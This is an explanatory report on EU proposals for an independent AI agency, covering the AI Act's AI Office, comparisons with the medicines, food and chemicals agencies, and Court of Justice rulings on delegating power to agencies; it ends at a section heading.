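# Proposals for an independent European AI agency

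## What was proposed and what the AI Act created instead

The European Union regulates artificial intelligence mainly through the AI Act, a 2024 law that places duties on companies according to how much harm their AI could do. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models (models that can perform many tasks, such as those behind chatbots). National authorities enforce most of the rest. Some members of the European Parliament (MEPs) and some academics wanted a separate European agency to oversee AI instead. The EU already has agencies for medicines (the European Medicines Agency, EMA), food safety (the European Food Safety Authority, EFSA) and chemicals (the European Chemicals Agency, ECHA).

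### Who makes and enforces EU law

The Commission is the EU's executive and, with few exceptions, the only body that can propose an EU law. The European Parliament, elected by citizens, and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, then amend and adopt the proposal. They settle their differences in closed talks with the Commission, called trilogues. Parliament can ask the Commission to propose a law. If the Commission declines, it must give detailed reasons, as Evas explains in *European framework on ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020). National authorities do most of the enforcement, but the Commission itself investigates and fines companies in a few fields, such as competition law.

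A decentralised agency is a body that EU legislation sets up outside the Commission. It has legal personality, so it can hire, hold property, sue and be sued in its own name. An executive director runs it under a management board, on which member states usually hold most of the seats. It has its own budget, and Parliament signs off its accounts every year. A Commission department, or directorate-general (DG), has no legal personality, so its acts are legally those of the Commission. Its director-general works under a commissioner, its funding comes from the Commission's budget, and it answers to Parliament through the commissioners. The Commission also creates executive agencies to run spending programmes, but they cannot enforce law against private companies.

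### Parliament's first requests, 2017 to 2020

The European Parliament first raised the idea in February 2017, in *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution mostly about liability for damage caused by robots. MEPs asked the Commission to consider whether the EU should have an agency for robotics and AI. The agency would supply technical, ethical and regulatory expertise to public authorities, monitor robotics across sectors, identify best practice and, where appropriate, recommend regulation. MEPs wanted it to have a proper budget and a staff of regulators and outside experts. They also asked the Commission to consider whether the agency should keep a register of advanced robots. None of these tasks involved giving orders to companies. The request was tentative, and the resolution's paragraph on annual reporting mentions the agency with the words "if created".

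Ibán García del Blanco, a Spanish Socialist, went further in 2020. He was rapporteur for a report on the ethics of AI, which made him the MEP responsible for drafting Parliament's text, and his draft centred on a European Agency for Artificial Intelligence. Parltrack's *128 Amendments of Karen MELCHIOR related to 2020/2012(INL)* (2020) includes the agency's tasks because Melchior, a Danish liberal, proposed deleting them. The agency was to supervise how a new AI regulation was applied, issue guidance, coordinate the national authorities, develop a European certificate of ethical compliance and support exchanges with civil society. High-risk technologies would have to pass an assessment. The agency would write the criteria, and national bodies would carry out and verify the assessments, so companies would still deal mainly with their national authority.

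When the Legal Affairs Committee debated the draft on 12 May 2020, a large majority of the political groups questioned the need for a new agency, according to Agence Europe's *Idea of a European artificial intelligence agency is controversial in European Parliament*. These included the centre-right EPP, the liberal Renew Europe, the far-right ID and apparently the conservative ECR (the bulletin prints "RCE"). García del Blanco offered to revise his text, but not for the sake of "accounting logic", and said he would give up the agency only if it added no value.

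Melchior's amendments show that the dispute was more about who should coordinate than about coordination itself. She suggested giving the job to a new or existing body and named three candidates: ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency; the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU institutions' own use of personal data; and the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about those institutions. All three reappear as examples in the committee's final report, the European Parliament's *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020). The operative text no longer included the European Agency for Artificial Intelligence. It instead assigned coordination to "the Commission and/or any relevant institutions, bodies, offices and agencies" that might later receive the task, wording that both supporters and opponents of an agency could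 vote for.

The European Parliament adopted the resolution on 20 October 2020 by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions. MEPs had removed the agency from the text before the vote, so the result is poor evidence of support for one. Under the resolution, national authorities would assess high-risk technologies and issue the certificates. A coordinating body would help with guidance and monitoring, and would work with the national authorities on binding guidelines for how to run the assessments. It would have no power to penalise companies.

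### The Commission's draft and Parliament's "AI Office"

The Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 left enforcement to national authorities and did not create an EU agency. A European Artificial Intelligence Board would coordinate the national authorities and advise the Commission. *The E.U.'s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) describes a Board made up of member state and EU representatives and chaired by the Commission. The Board would have neither independence nor legal personality, which *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (2021) calls a "quite significant" departure from other EU laws. It could issue recommendations but could not bind companies.

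Others outside the EU institutions asked for more. Before the draft came out, the SHERPA research project's *European Agency for AI* had called for an independent agency that would, among other tasks, recommend changes to the law and identify red lines for uses of AI that violate human rights. *Foundations for the Future* (2021) also describes a hypothetical agency, a foresight body independent of the Commission that would propose new categories of high-risk AI. Neither list of tasks includes fining companies.

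In November 2022 Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, circulated a text that replaced the Board with an "AI Office". Unlike today's AI Office, which is part of the Commission, this would have been a separate body. PYMNTS, a trade news site summarising a report by the news outlet Euractiv, described it as little short of a new EU agency. It would have its own legal personality, funding and staff, and would answer to Parliament and the Council. It would mostly provide support, by advising national authorities, providing training, giving opinions on technical standards, reporting annually on how the Act was working, and holding consultations twice a year. Its one binding power would be to decide, within three months, which national authority should handle a case when the authorities seriously disagreed.

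DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies, welcomed the plan in its statement *The case for an EU AI Agency*, but described broader powers for the agency. It referred to binding decisions on technical standards and regulatory sandboxes (supervised environments where companies test new systems). PYMNTS mentions only opinions and recommendations on those subjects, so the association was probably describing the agency it hoped for. Nobody, including the association, had proposed giving the agency the power to impose fines.

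Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 14 June 2023 and kept the separate body. The AI Office would be an independent body of the Union with legal personality and a seat in Brussels, under a management board with a representative from each national supervisory authority. ChatGPT had come out in the meantime, and Parliament had written duties for "foundation models", roughly what the final Act calls general-purpose AI models. The Office would monitor these models and hold regular talks with their developers. It would also mediate serious disagreements between national authorities, which would keep the power to fine companies.

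### The deal of December 2023

Parliament and the Council reached political agreement on the Act on 8 December 2023. On 24 January 2024, before they had formally adopted it, the Commission created the AI Office "as a matter of urgency" through its own decision, *Commission Decision Establishing the European AI Office* (2024). The Office sits in the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CNECT), the Commission's digital policy department, and works under that department's annual management plan. Its first officials were to come from within DG CNECT, and its operating money from the EU's Digital Europe spending programme. It has since grown to more than 140 staff, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

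Under the decision, the Office develops tests for general-purpose models, monitors for unforeseen risks and investigates possible infringements. The Commission takes enforcement decisions, with the Office assisting. The Office must also support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI and contribute to European competitiveness. Regulators that also promote the industry they supervise have long caused concern in other fields. A separate agency would raise the same concern unless legislators left promotion out of its mandate, and at least one group, the association of small companies, wanted the agency to help its members find funding.

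Article 3 of the AI Act defines the AI Office as the Commission's "function" of contributing to the implementation and supervision of the rules, and every reference to the Office in the Act counts as a reference to the Commission. *First Analysis of the EU Artifical Intelligence Act* (2024) notes that the Commission can fine providers that breach the rules on general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million. The Act also keeps the Board, which is made up of one representative from each member state and chaired by one of them. The Act gives neither the Board nor any other body the only hard power in the 2022 text, which was to settle disputes between national authorities with binding force.

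In its texts from 2017 to 2023, Parliament proposed an independent EU body with almost no authority over AI developers. The Act left out that body and gave the Commission real authority over the largest developers, more than Parliament had ever sought for the independent body.

Legislators' reasons for this choice are only partly documented, and the best-documented objection to an agency is its cost. PYMNTS reported that conservative MEPs had resisted an AI agency for budgetary reasons, and Competition Policy International's *EU Looks To Create AI Definition & Data Act Amendments* reports that member states also objected. Both pieces described earlier resistance and appeared a year before the final deal, so it is only an inference, though a reasonable one, that the same objections prevailed in the trilogue.

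General-purpose models probably mattered as well, though this too is inferred from the sequence of events. The Commission's 2021 draft had no dedicated rules for them. Once legislators had decided that one EU-level body should supervise a small number of very large developers, they needed an enforcer that could investigate and fine from the start, as the Commission already did in competition cases. A new agency would first have had to appoint a director and a board and find a building. It would also have been subject to the Meroni doctrine, a rule from a 1958 court judgment that lets legislators give an outside body only limited discretion.

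### Who compared an AI agency with EMA and EFSA

The comparison with the medicines and food agencies, EMA and EFSA, comes from an academic paper, *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024). The paper does not name ECHA, the chemicals agency. Parliament named no model agency in its 2017 request, and its examples in 2020 were ENISA, the Data Protection Supervisor and the Ombudsman. DIGITAL SME pointed to ENISA and to Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. *Foundations for the Future* uses the Ombudsman and the European Court of Auditors as comparisons, both of which oversee public bodies.

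Novelli and colleagues start from three possible designs at EU level:

- **Commission.** A new or existing department takes on AI, and the Commission keeps control of policy and enforcement.
- **Agency.** A new agency, or an existing one with a wider remit, does the work at arm's length, and the Commission has less day-to-day control.
- **Hybrid.** A Commission department holds AI tasks and works with one or more agencies.

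They prefer the hybrid because they think it balances the strengths and weaknesses of the other two. They class the current AI Office as mainly the Commission design.

Later in the paper, they call it "potentially more effective" to turn the AI Office into a decentralised agency with its own legal identity, like EFSA and EMA, and the conclusion lists this as the first of their five proposals. They never explain how this fits with their preference for the hybrid. They expect such an agency to be freer from the Commission's political agenda, with a defined mission and the power to issue binding decisions, subject to appeal and court review. EFSA and EMA are odd models for an agency that issues binding decisions, since both mainly give scientific opinions on which others act.

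The two positions are closer than they look. Novelli and colleagues worry about "agency drift", in which an agency's work comes to conflict with the Commission's wishes, and one of their remedies is for the Commission to keep units that duplicate the agency's. An agency with a duplicate unit in DG CNECT is more or less the hybrid. Novelli and colleagues also concede that an agency could become isolated from the other institutions, or could use its independence to avoid work, for instance by declaring that only "pure AI" falls within its remit. They also see a risk to democratic legitimacy when bodies at some distance from elected politicians gain power.

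They fear that the Commission's confidentiality rules will keep the AI Office's work from public view, and they cite Frontex, the EU's border agency, as an example of the transparency problems to avoid. But Frontex has those problems despite having its own legal personality, so this complaint supports a separate agency less than it seems to.

### More power for the Commission's Office in 2026

Two years after the 2024 AI Act, legislators gave the Commission's AI Office more responsibilities. The Act had already made the Office responsible for AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company, such as a chatbot that runs on its maker's own model. For those systems the Office had only some of the powers of national market surveillance authorities, which check whether products comply with EU law, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). National authorities handled most other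 AI systems, as Marcelin describes in *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026). In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation to simplify the Act. Under the proposal, the Office would have exclusive competence over systems built on the same company's model (except products covered by EU safety laws) and over AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

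Italy, Germany and other governments objected that the plan would undermine national regulators, as Bertuzzi reported in *Can EU plans to centralize AI law enforcement endure pushback* (2026). They asked for limits on the new competences, a clearer division of responsibility and exemptions for sensitive areas. A compromise draft in the Council allowed the Office to open an investigation on reasonable suspicion of a breach, whereas the previous draft had required it to. The compromise also spelled out powers to inspect premises, documents and data, much like those of competition investigators, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*.

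Parliament approved the final regulation on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. The Office's exclusive competence took effect on 2 August, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The governments had objected to losing powers to Brussels. An agency with the same competences would also take those powers away, but it would give each government a seat on its management board, which DG CNECT does not.

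### The reviews of 2028 and 2029

The AI Act as adopted in 2024 left open whether to create an agency. Article 112 requires the Commission to evaluate the AI Office by 2 August 2028, including whether it has sufficient powers and competences and whether it should be upgraded and given more resources. By 2 August 2029 the Commission must report on the structure of enforcement more broadly, including "the possible need for a Union agency" to resolve any shortcomings, and must propose amendments to the Act where appropriate. The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the agreed text of the 2026 regulation, whose preamble still refers to Article 112 as a continuing duty of review, though only in connection with the Act's list of prohibited practices.

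Ahead of 2029, Pavlidis (2025) takes up the question again in *From the AI Act to a European AI Agency*, and Bruegel's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026) proposes moving some of the Commission's enforcement powers to an independent agency. The Commission writes both official reviews, so it will be judging its own Office, and if it finds that an agency should take over, only the Commission can propose the law to create one.

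## How EMA, EFSA and ECHA work and how they have performed

EMA opened in 1995, EFSA in 2002 and ECHA in 2007, so all three have long records to compare with the proposals for an AI agency. Companies supply evidence on a product, the agency assesses it, and the Commission takes the binding decision. This arrangement partly reflects the Meroni doctrine. However, ECHA takes some binding decisions itself.

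### A new medicine at EMA

A company that wants to sell a new medicine across the EU sends EMA the results of laboratory studies and clinical trials that it designed and paid for. EMA's Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use, made up mainly of experts nominated by national governments, picks two members to lead the assessment. The national medicines authorities of those two members do much of the work. The committee has 210 days to reach an opinion, not counting the time the company takes to answer its questions.

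The Commission makes the final decision on authorisation, which applies in every member state, and it almost always follows the committee's opinion. EMA has no appeal board, but a company that receives a negative opinion can ask for a re-examination under different lead assessors. It can then challenge the Commission's decision in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts.

The committee recommended 104 medicines for human use in 2025, 38 of them with a new active substance, according to EMA's *Annual activity report 2025* (2026). The assessment clock stopped for an average of 159 days while companies prepared their answers to the committee's questions. An application that also used the full 210 days of assessment would therefore take about a year to reach the Commission. In response to complaints about speed, EMA's management board says that the average stop has fallen since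 its peak in 2022 and that staff are simplifying the assessment templates. Only three of the year's recommendations followed an accelerated assessment.

EMA's worst defeats in court have concerned its outside experts. In 2020 the General Court annulled the refusal to authorise Aplidin, a cancer drug made by the Spanish company Pharma Mar, because experts had links to a university hospital with an interest in rival treatments. Germany and Estonia appealed, and in 2023 the Court of Justice overturned the judgment, holding that the General Court had been wrong to treat the hospital as a pharmaceutical company under EMA's rules. In March 2024, however, the Court of Justice annulled the refusal to authorise Hopveus, D & A Pharma's treatment for alcohol dependence, partly because an expert EMA had consulted was also working on a rival product.

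The people who know most about a disease have often worked on drugs for it. EMA loses expertise if it excludes them all, but risks having its decision overturned if it keeps them. EMA was involved in 12 court cases in 2025, and its board reports that work on conflict-of-interest controls is continuing.

### A pesticide at EFSA

EU food law separates risk assessment, the scientific judgement of how dangerous something is, from risk management, the decision on what to do about it. EFSA does only risk assessment. For pesticides, the maker of an active substance submits its safety studies to one member state, whose authority drafts an assessment. EFSA then organises a review by experts from the other member states and publishes its conclusion. The Commission proposes to approve or refuse the substance, national governments vote on the proposal, and national authorities authorise the individual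 products that contain it. The company can challenge the Commission's decision in the General Court.

The dispute over glyphosate, the most widely used weedkiller, put the most strain on this arrangement. In March 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Eight months later EFSA concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer in people. The cancer agency had relied on published research and had also considered commercial mixtures, while EFSA had assessed glyphosate itself and had included unpublished studies paid for by the manufacturers. Critics objected that outsiders could not check those studies. EFSA replied that the law makes companies pay for safety tests so that taxpayers do not have to, and that its reviewers had examined the underlying data.

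The critics won greater access to the evidence EFSA uses. In March 2019 the General Court annulled EFSA's refusals to release parts of the cancer and toxicity studies. Later that year legislators adopted the Transparency Regulation, which has applied since 2021. Companies must now notify EFSA of studies when they commission them, which makes unfavourable results harder to withhold. EFSA must publish the evidence behind an application, except for material that a company has justified keeping confidential. It issued 518 decisions on confidentiality claims in 2025, according to its *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026).

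Openness did not end the dispute over glyphosate. In 2023 EFSA found no "critical area of concern" that would rule out renewing the herbicide's approval, though it listed gaps in the data. EU governments did not reach the required majority for or against renewal, and the Commission renewed the approval for ten years. Critics of that decision therefore had as much reason to object to the Commission as to EFSA.

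EFSA also has a problem with speed. It met its deadline on 89% of questions in 2025 but on only 69% of pesticide applications. Files for a selection of regulated products took 767 days on average, down from 815 in 2024, according to EFSA's preliminary figures. At the end of the year 345 pesticide questions were open, and EFSA expects to close about 65 a year, so clearing them would take more than five years. The backlog looks worse for renewals of existing substances, with 11 closed and 165 open. Some of these files are with national authorities or waiting for the company, so EFSA is not responsible for the whole backlog. EFSA blames poor applications and a shortage of pesticide assessors in its own offices and in the member states. It aims to cut the time per question by 20% between 2023 and the end of 2027.

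The Commission also causes delays. EFSA's backlog excludes 1,548 questions on health claims for plant products, which have waited more than ten years for a decision from the risk managers.

### A chemical at ECHA

ECHA's main law is REACH, a 2006 regulation under which a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a chemical a year must register it by filing a dossier on its properties and safe use. ECHA checks that the dossier is complete and that the company has paid, then issues a registration number. It made 13,600 positive and 151 negative registration decisions in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Software does most of the checking, and staff looked at about a third of the dossiers by hand. A registration confirms that the dossier contains the required information, not that ECHA considers the chemical safe.

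ECHA later picks some dossiers for a compliance check, which tests whether the information is good enough. If data are missing, it drafts a decision ordering the company to supply them, and the company and the national authorities comment. ECHA can adopt the decision if a committee of member state representatives agrees unanimously on any changes the authorities propose. Otherwise the matter goes to the Commission. The company can appeal to ECHA's Board of Appeal, which has legal and technical members, and then to the General Court. An appeal suspends the decision. Companies filed nine appeals under REACH in 2025.

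ECHA only advises on the strongest measures, restriction and authorisation. A restriction limits or bans a chemical across the EU. Authorisation bans the most dangerous listed substances after a set date unless a company obtains permission for a particular use. In both cases, one ECHA committee assesses the risks and another assesses the economic effects, and the Commission decides after national governments have voted.

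ECHA's compliance checks have exposed a lot of poor data. In 2025 it carried out 214 checks and adopted 208 final decisions asking for more information. Some of those decisions arose from earlier checks, and ECHA tends to select dossiers it already suspects, so these figures do not show what share of all dossiers is deficient. ECHA also assessed 241 replies to such decisions and found 70% sufficient, according to Product Safety Letter's *ECHA Faulted 208 for REACH Data in 2025* (2026). The rest still lacked information that companies were under a binding order to supply.

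REACH originally required ECHA to check at least 5% of dossiers in each tonnage band. The Commission raised this to 20% in 2020, after years of complaints about data quality. By the end of 2025 ECHA had checked 23.5% of all dossiers submitted, according to ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations* (2026). It made 214 checks in 2025, down from the 313 that the National Law Review reported for 2024. ECHA had planned to conclude 200 full checks in 2025 and completed 190. It attributes the missed targets in its evaluation work to changes in team capacity and IT problems in the first half of the year.

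When a company ignores an order, ECHA informs the national authorities, which inspect and punish. ECHA has no mandate to inspect in member states and concedes that it cannot confirm that only registered or authorised chemicals are on the market. It can revoke or invalidate a registration, and took 206 such decisions in 2025, some against companies that no longer existed.

Restrictions are slower. In January 2023 five governments proposed restricting PFAS, a family of thousands of long-lasting chemicals used in products such as frying pans and semiconductors. Under REACH, the risk committee has nine months to give its opinion and the economic committee has twelve. Neither had delivered its final opinion by the end of 2025. ECHA had planned for no restriction opinions that year and delivered none, so it recorded the target as 100% met and listed its indicator for opinions within the legal deadline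 as "N/A".

In ECHA's defence, the proposal covers an unusually large group of substances and drew more than 5,600 comments. ECHA also depends on governments to nominate members to the two committees, and only 70.8% of the seats were filled. The committees finished their work on the proposal on lead in shooting and fishing in late 2022, and the Commission was still deciding on it in 2025. ECHA did better on authorisations. It gave opinions on 40 uses, against a planned 35, and all but one were on time.

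### Who pays, and what that does to independence

According to their own figures for 2025, the three agencies are funded in very different ways. EFSA's *Annual Accounts 2025* (2026) confirm that the EU budget funds it. EMA's staff number comes from its *Key figures in 2025*.

| | EMA | EFSA | ECHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 1,035 | 590 full-time posts | 596 |
| Budget or revenue | €600.2 million | €164.0 million | €138.4 million |
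| Share from industry fees | 91.4% | None | About 28% |

Fees have allowed EMA to grow steadily. It collected €409 million in 2024 and budgeted for €549 million in 2025, when a new fee regulation took effect, according to EMA's *Budget 2026* (2025). Companies keep developing medicines and pay annual fees on those already on sale. In 2025, EMA passed €234.7 million, more than a third of its revenue, to national authorities for their assessments, so the system needs more people than EMA itself employs.

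ECHA relies on one-off fees, and its income became smaller and less predictable after the last big registration deadline in 2018, according to ECHA's *Commission strengthens European Chemicals Agency* (2025). ECHA had budgeted for an inflation increase in its fees in April 2025, but the increase came in November, and ECHA cut its forecast of REACH fees by €3.2 million. Fees for biocides, such as disinfectants, brought in more than expected, but ECHA kept a separate budget for them, so the Commission had to move €1.5 million of its own contribution from one budget to the other. The National Law Review reported that in June 2026 Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to merge ECHA's three budgets and create a reserve fund, capped at first at 10% of its fees.

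ECHA has also tended to receive new work before the staff to do it. At the end of 2025, only about half of its permanent-type posts for environmental laws were filled, since many were due to arrive in 2026. Although ECHA has legal personality and a budget line, it still depended on the Commission's and legislators' timetable.

EMA draws nine-tenths of its income from drug companies, which invites suspicion about their influence. It is protected because legislation sets the fees and companies pay them whether or not the opinion is favourable. The fees are more likely to create pressure for speed, because applicants who pay expect prompt service. EFSA has no fee income, yet it had the most bitter dispute of the three agencies over industry influence. That dispute was about who produced the data, so public funding of the agency could not have settled it.

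The agencies try to limit personal conflicts of interest by making experts declare their interests. EFSA processed 3,089 experts' declarations in 2025 and excluded eight people from scientific groups, four of them in pesticides. It also checks a sample afterwards, and found omissions in 14 of 28 individual declarations from contractors, grant recipients and outside advisers, though it concluded that none hid a relevant conflict. That is a high rate of omissions for an agency that is outsourcing more of its work. ECHA faced public criticism over a contract for background research, and in 2025 it tightened its conflict-of-interest rules for procurement.

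In a 2025 survey, 76% of respondents were satisfied with EFSA's impartiality. Satisfaction with its risk assessment as a whole was 88% among partner organisations and experts but 52% among consumer groups, NGOs and academics.

Distance from the Commission has not kept these agencies out of industrial policy either. EFSA lists competitiveness among its reasons for working faster. Moran (2026) reported in *2025 annual report reflects the changing role of EMA* that EMA now has an explicit role in strengthening the EU's position in drug development and manufacturing. Even if legislators initially left industry promotion out of an AI agency's mandate, they could add it later.

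### How far the comparison holds for an AI model

The AI Act does not require a licence for general-purpose AI models, so a company can sell one before any official has examined it. An agency like EMA would have no stage at which to give its opinion. The developer must document the model and, if training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (a count of the calculations performed), notify the Commission. The Act presumes that a model above this threshold poses systemic risk, so the developer must also test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Copying EMA or EFSA in full would mean adding a licensing system to the Act, a much bigger change than moving the AI Office out of DG CNECT.

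Testing methods are also less settled for AI models than in toxicology. Toxicologists have internationally agreed methods for many of the effects they study, and laboratories must follow Good Laboratory Practice, a set of rules that inspectors can check. EFSA completed 17 audits of studies in 2025, and in one case the national inspectors could not confirm that the laboratory had followed the rules. AI developers and outside evaluators are still working out how to measure dangerous abilities, and a result can change with the instructions, tools and time a model receives. An AI agency would have to help write a standard list of tests as well as check files against it.

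Unlike a registered chemical, an AI model can change after release, because its developer can retrain it, add tools to it or remove a safeguard. Novelli and colleagues suggest borrowing an idea from medicine, in which a company describes its planned changes and how it will test them, and the regulator approves the plan before the product goes on sale. They accept that this would not catch spontaneous changes. It also requires an assessment before sale. Some high-risk AI systems undergo one, but general-purpose models do not, so for them the plan could at most be part of the developer's documentation.

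EFSA's 767 days would be far too long for an AI agency. Leading developers replace their models within months, so an opinion delivered after two years would concern a product that few people still used.

Of the three agencies' procedures, ECHA's compliance checks most resemble the Commission's present arrangement for AI. A company produces the safety file, and officials examine it and demand what is missing, even if the product is already on the market. ECHA received almost 14,000 dossiers in 2025, while only a small number of companies build the most capable AI models, so the AI Office could examine every one of their files instead of a sample. The present arrangement also has stronger enforcement, because the Office is part of the Commission, which can fine developers, whereas ECHA has to refer companies that refuse to comply to national inspectors.

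An AI agency could also use scientific committees. The AI Act already provides for something similar, a panel of independent experts that can alert the Commission to a model with systemic risk. ECHA's vacancies show the risk of relying on governments to fill such seats. EMA's practice of paying national authorities for assessments would be harder to copy, because few national authorities are likely to have people who can test the most advanced models.

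The agency would need conflict-of-interest rules from the first day, but they would reduce the supply of eligible experts. Many specialists in advanced AI have worked for one of the large developers, hold shares in one or depend on one for research access. After the Hopveus judgment, a developer would probably search the background of every expert behind an unwelcome decision for ties to a competitor. The agency would need enough specialists on its own staff to do without some outside experts.

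Fees would work if developers paid them annually. A charge per model would repeat ECHA's trouble with one-off registrations, and with so few payers, one company's delayed release could cause a budget shortfall. Annual fees would be steadier, though the agency would then depend on a handful of firms, a narrower base than EMA's.

An appeal board with technical members could also settle disputes that judges find difficult, such as whether a test result supports the agency's conclusion. An AI agency should not copy ECHA's rule that an appeal suspends the decision. Developers can already contest the classification of a model as posing systemic risk, and Novelli and colleagues expect rich companies to use that right to delay the stricter duties. If an appeal suspended an order to fix a model, the developer might retire the model before the board ruled.

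## What EU law allows an agency to decide

An agency that could fine AI developers or order a model off the market would have more power over companies than EMA, EFSA or ECHA. The EU treaties mention agencies, for instance by letting companies challenge agencies' acts in court, but contain no rule on how much power legislators can give them. The limits come from a few Court of Justice judgments, starting with *Meroni* in 1958.

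### Meroni, 1958

The case arose in the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU whose executive was the High Authority. Imported scrap iron cost more than local scrap, so the High Authority made steelmakers pay into a fund that evened out the difference. Two private-law bodies in Brussels ran the fund and worked out what each company owed. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, contested its bill. The High Authority had no control over how the two bodies used their powers, and the Court had no jurisdiction over their acts, according to *Assessment ECJ Case C 270 12 and relevance for the SRM* (2014).

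The Court ruled for Meroni. In the passage that Patrin (2021) picks out as central, it held that an institution may delegate "clearly defined executive powers" if a court can strictly review their use against objective criteria, but not "a wide margin of discretion" that would let the recipient make economic policy. Delegating such discretion would replace the institution's choices with the recipient's, which the Court called "an actual transfer of responsibility".

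The High Authority had kept the right to refuse approval of the two bodies' decisions, but the Court held that this was not enough to make the delegation lawful. Legislators therefore could not lawfully give an AI agency wide discretion simply by adding a Commission veto.

*Meroni* was decided under a treaty that has since expired, but the Court still applies the judgment. The judgment rests on institutional balance, the idea that the treaties divide power among named institutions, which cannot transfer their share to another body.

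### Short selling, 2014

In 2012 legislators gave ESMA, the EU's securities-markets authority, an emergency power to restrict short selling, in which traders sell shares they do not own and hope to buy them more cheaply later. ESMA's restrictions could apply across the EU and overrode national regulators' measures. The United Kingdom, then a member state, asked the Court to annul the power, arguing that it gave ESMA too much political discretion.

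The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld ESMA's powers. Its press release, *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014), sets out the conditions that made them lawful. ESMA could act only against a cross-border threat to financial markets or financial stability, and only if national authorities had done nothing or too little. It had to weigh the benefits of a measure against the harm to markets, consult the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system, and review the measure at least every three months. The Commission could define more closely what counted as a threat. The Court concluded that the powers were "precisely delineated" and open to judicial review.

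ESMA still had to use its judgement, so the ruling went further than *Meroni*. Mendes (2016) reads it as allowing legislators to give agencies discretion if they define it precisely and courts can review it. ESMA also differed from the two Brussels bodies. The EU legislature had created it, as European Law Blog's *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU?* (2014) points out, and by then the treaties expressly allowed courts to review agencies' acts.

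It is less clear how far the ruling extends beyond emergencies. Brick Court Chambers' *Short selling regulation upheld* (2014) notes that the Court had to stress how narrow ESMA's power was. The chambers' barristers had argued the losing side, but the list of conditions supports their reading. An AI agency would supervise companies permanently, which goes much further than a ban that comes up for review every three months.

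### Article 114, the legal basis

Every EU law needs a legal basis in the treaties. For agencies that regulate markets, this is usually Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which allows the EU to harmonise national laws so that the internal market works. The United Kingdom argued that Article 114 could not support ESMA's power, but the Court held that legislators can use it to let an agency make decisions that bind individual companies as well as member states. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, had read the article differently. *The European Court of Justice selling us short?* criticises the judgment for its brevity and for not fully engaging with the Advocate General's arguments.

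The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114, so an agency to enforce it could probably use the same basis. In *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (2026), Zenner, an adviser to an MEP, and Koomen, a policy analyst, propose an agency to enforce the EU's main digital laws. They consider Article 114 the most plausible basis available, but concede that it was not designed for permanent supervisory bodies. Under Article 114, the Council votes by qualified majority, so a single government could not block the agency.

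### Banco Popular, 2024

The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU agency that deals with failing banks. In June 2017 it adopted a resolution scheme for the Spanish bank Banco Popular. A resolution scheme decides what happens to a failing bank and who bears the losses. Under this one, the SRB sold Banco Popular to a rival, Santander, for one euro. Two foundations asked the EU courts to annul the scheme.

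In June 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed their action because the SRB's scheme became binding only when the Commission endorsed it. They should have challenged the Commission's decision instead. The Commission has 24 hours to endorse a scheme or object to its discretionary parts. In the first 12 hours it can also ask the Council to object, for example because resolving the bank would not be in the public interest. If the Commission or the Council wants changes, the SRB has eight hours to make them.

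The Court used *Meroni* to explain why endorsement mattered. A scheme has to balance financial stability, the internal market, governments' control over their budgets, and the interests of shareholders and creditors. The Court treated this balancing as EU policy, on which the Commission or the Council must have the final say. It also held that the discretionary and technical parts of a scheme were too closely linked to separate, so the Commission had to take responsibility for the whole scheme. The Commission could replace the SRB's assessment with its own, which went beyond the veto in *Meroni*.

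The judgment is awkward for supporters of a strong AI agency because the Court also relied on the Commission's involvement, even though objective criteria already limited the SRB's discretion. Similar limits had been enough for ESMA in 2014. But the Court was interpreting a regulation that required the Commission's endorsement. The regulation's preamble, which the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Sentenza della Corte (Grande Sezione)* (2025) reproduces, gives the Commission the task of assessing the discretionary aspects. The judges did not have to decide whether a law without the endorsement requirement would be invalid.

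### ABLV, 2025

Eighteen months later the Court limited the scope of that ruling. ABLV, a Latvian bank, became unable to make payments in dollars in February 2018, after the US Treasury proposed to name it a money-laundering concern. The European Central Bank found that the bank was failing or likely to fail, and the SRB decided that resolution was not necessary in the public interest. ABLV argued that the SRB had no power to decide this.

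The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly case law digest* (2026) reports that the Court rejected the argument in December 2025. The Court said its 2024 findings concerned only resolution schemes and did not mean that the Single Resolution Board (SRB) could never adopt a binding act alone. To adopt a scheme, the SRB must judge whether the conditions are met and choose what to do with the bank. If it declines to adopt one, it does not have to make that choice. The SRB welcomed the confirmation that it did not need other institutions' endorsement to refuse to resolve a bank.

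Deciding whether resolving a bank serves the public interest involves discretion. After the ABLV case, it is hard to argue that every decision involving discretion needs the Commission's approval.

### What legislators have given ESMA and AMLA

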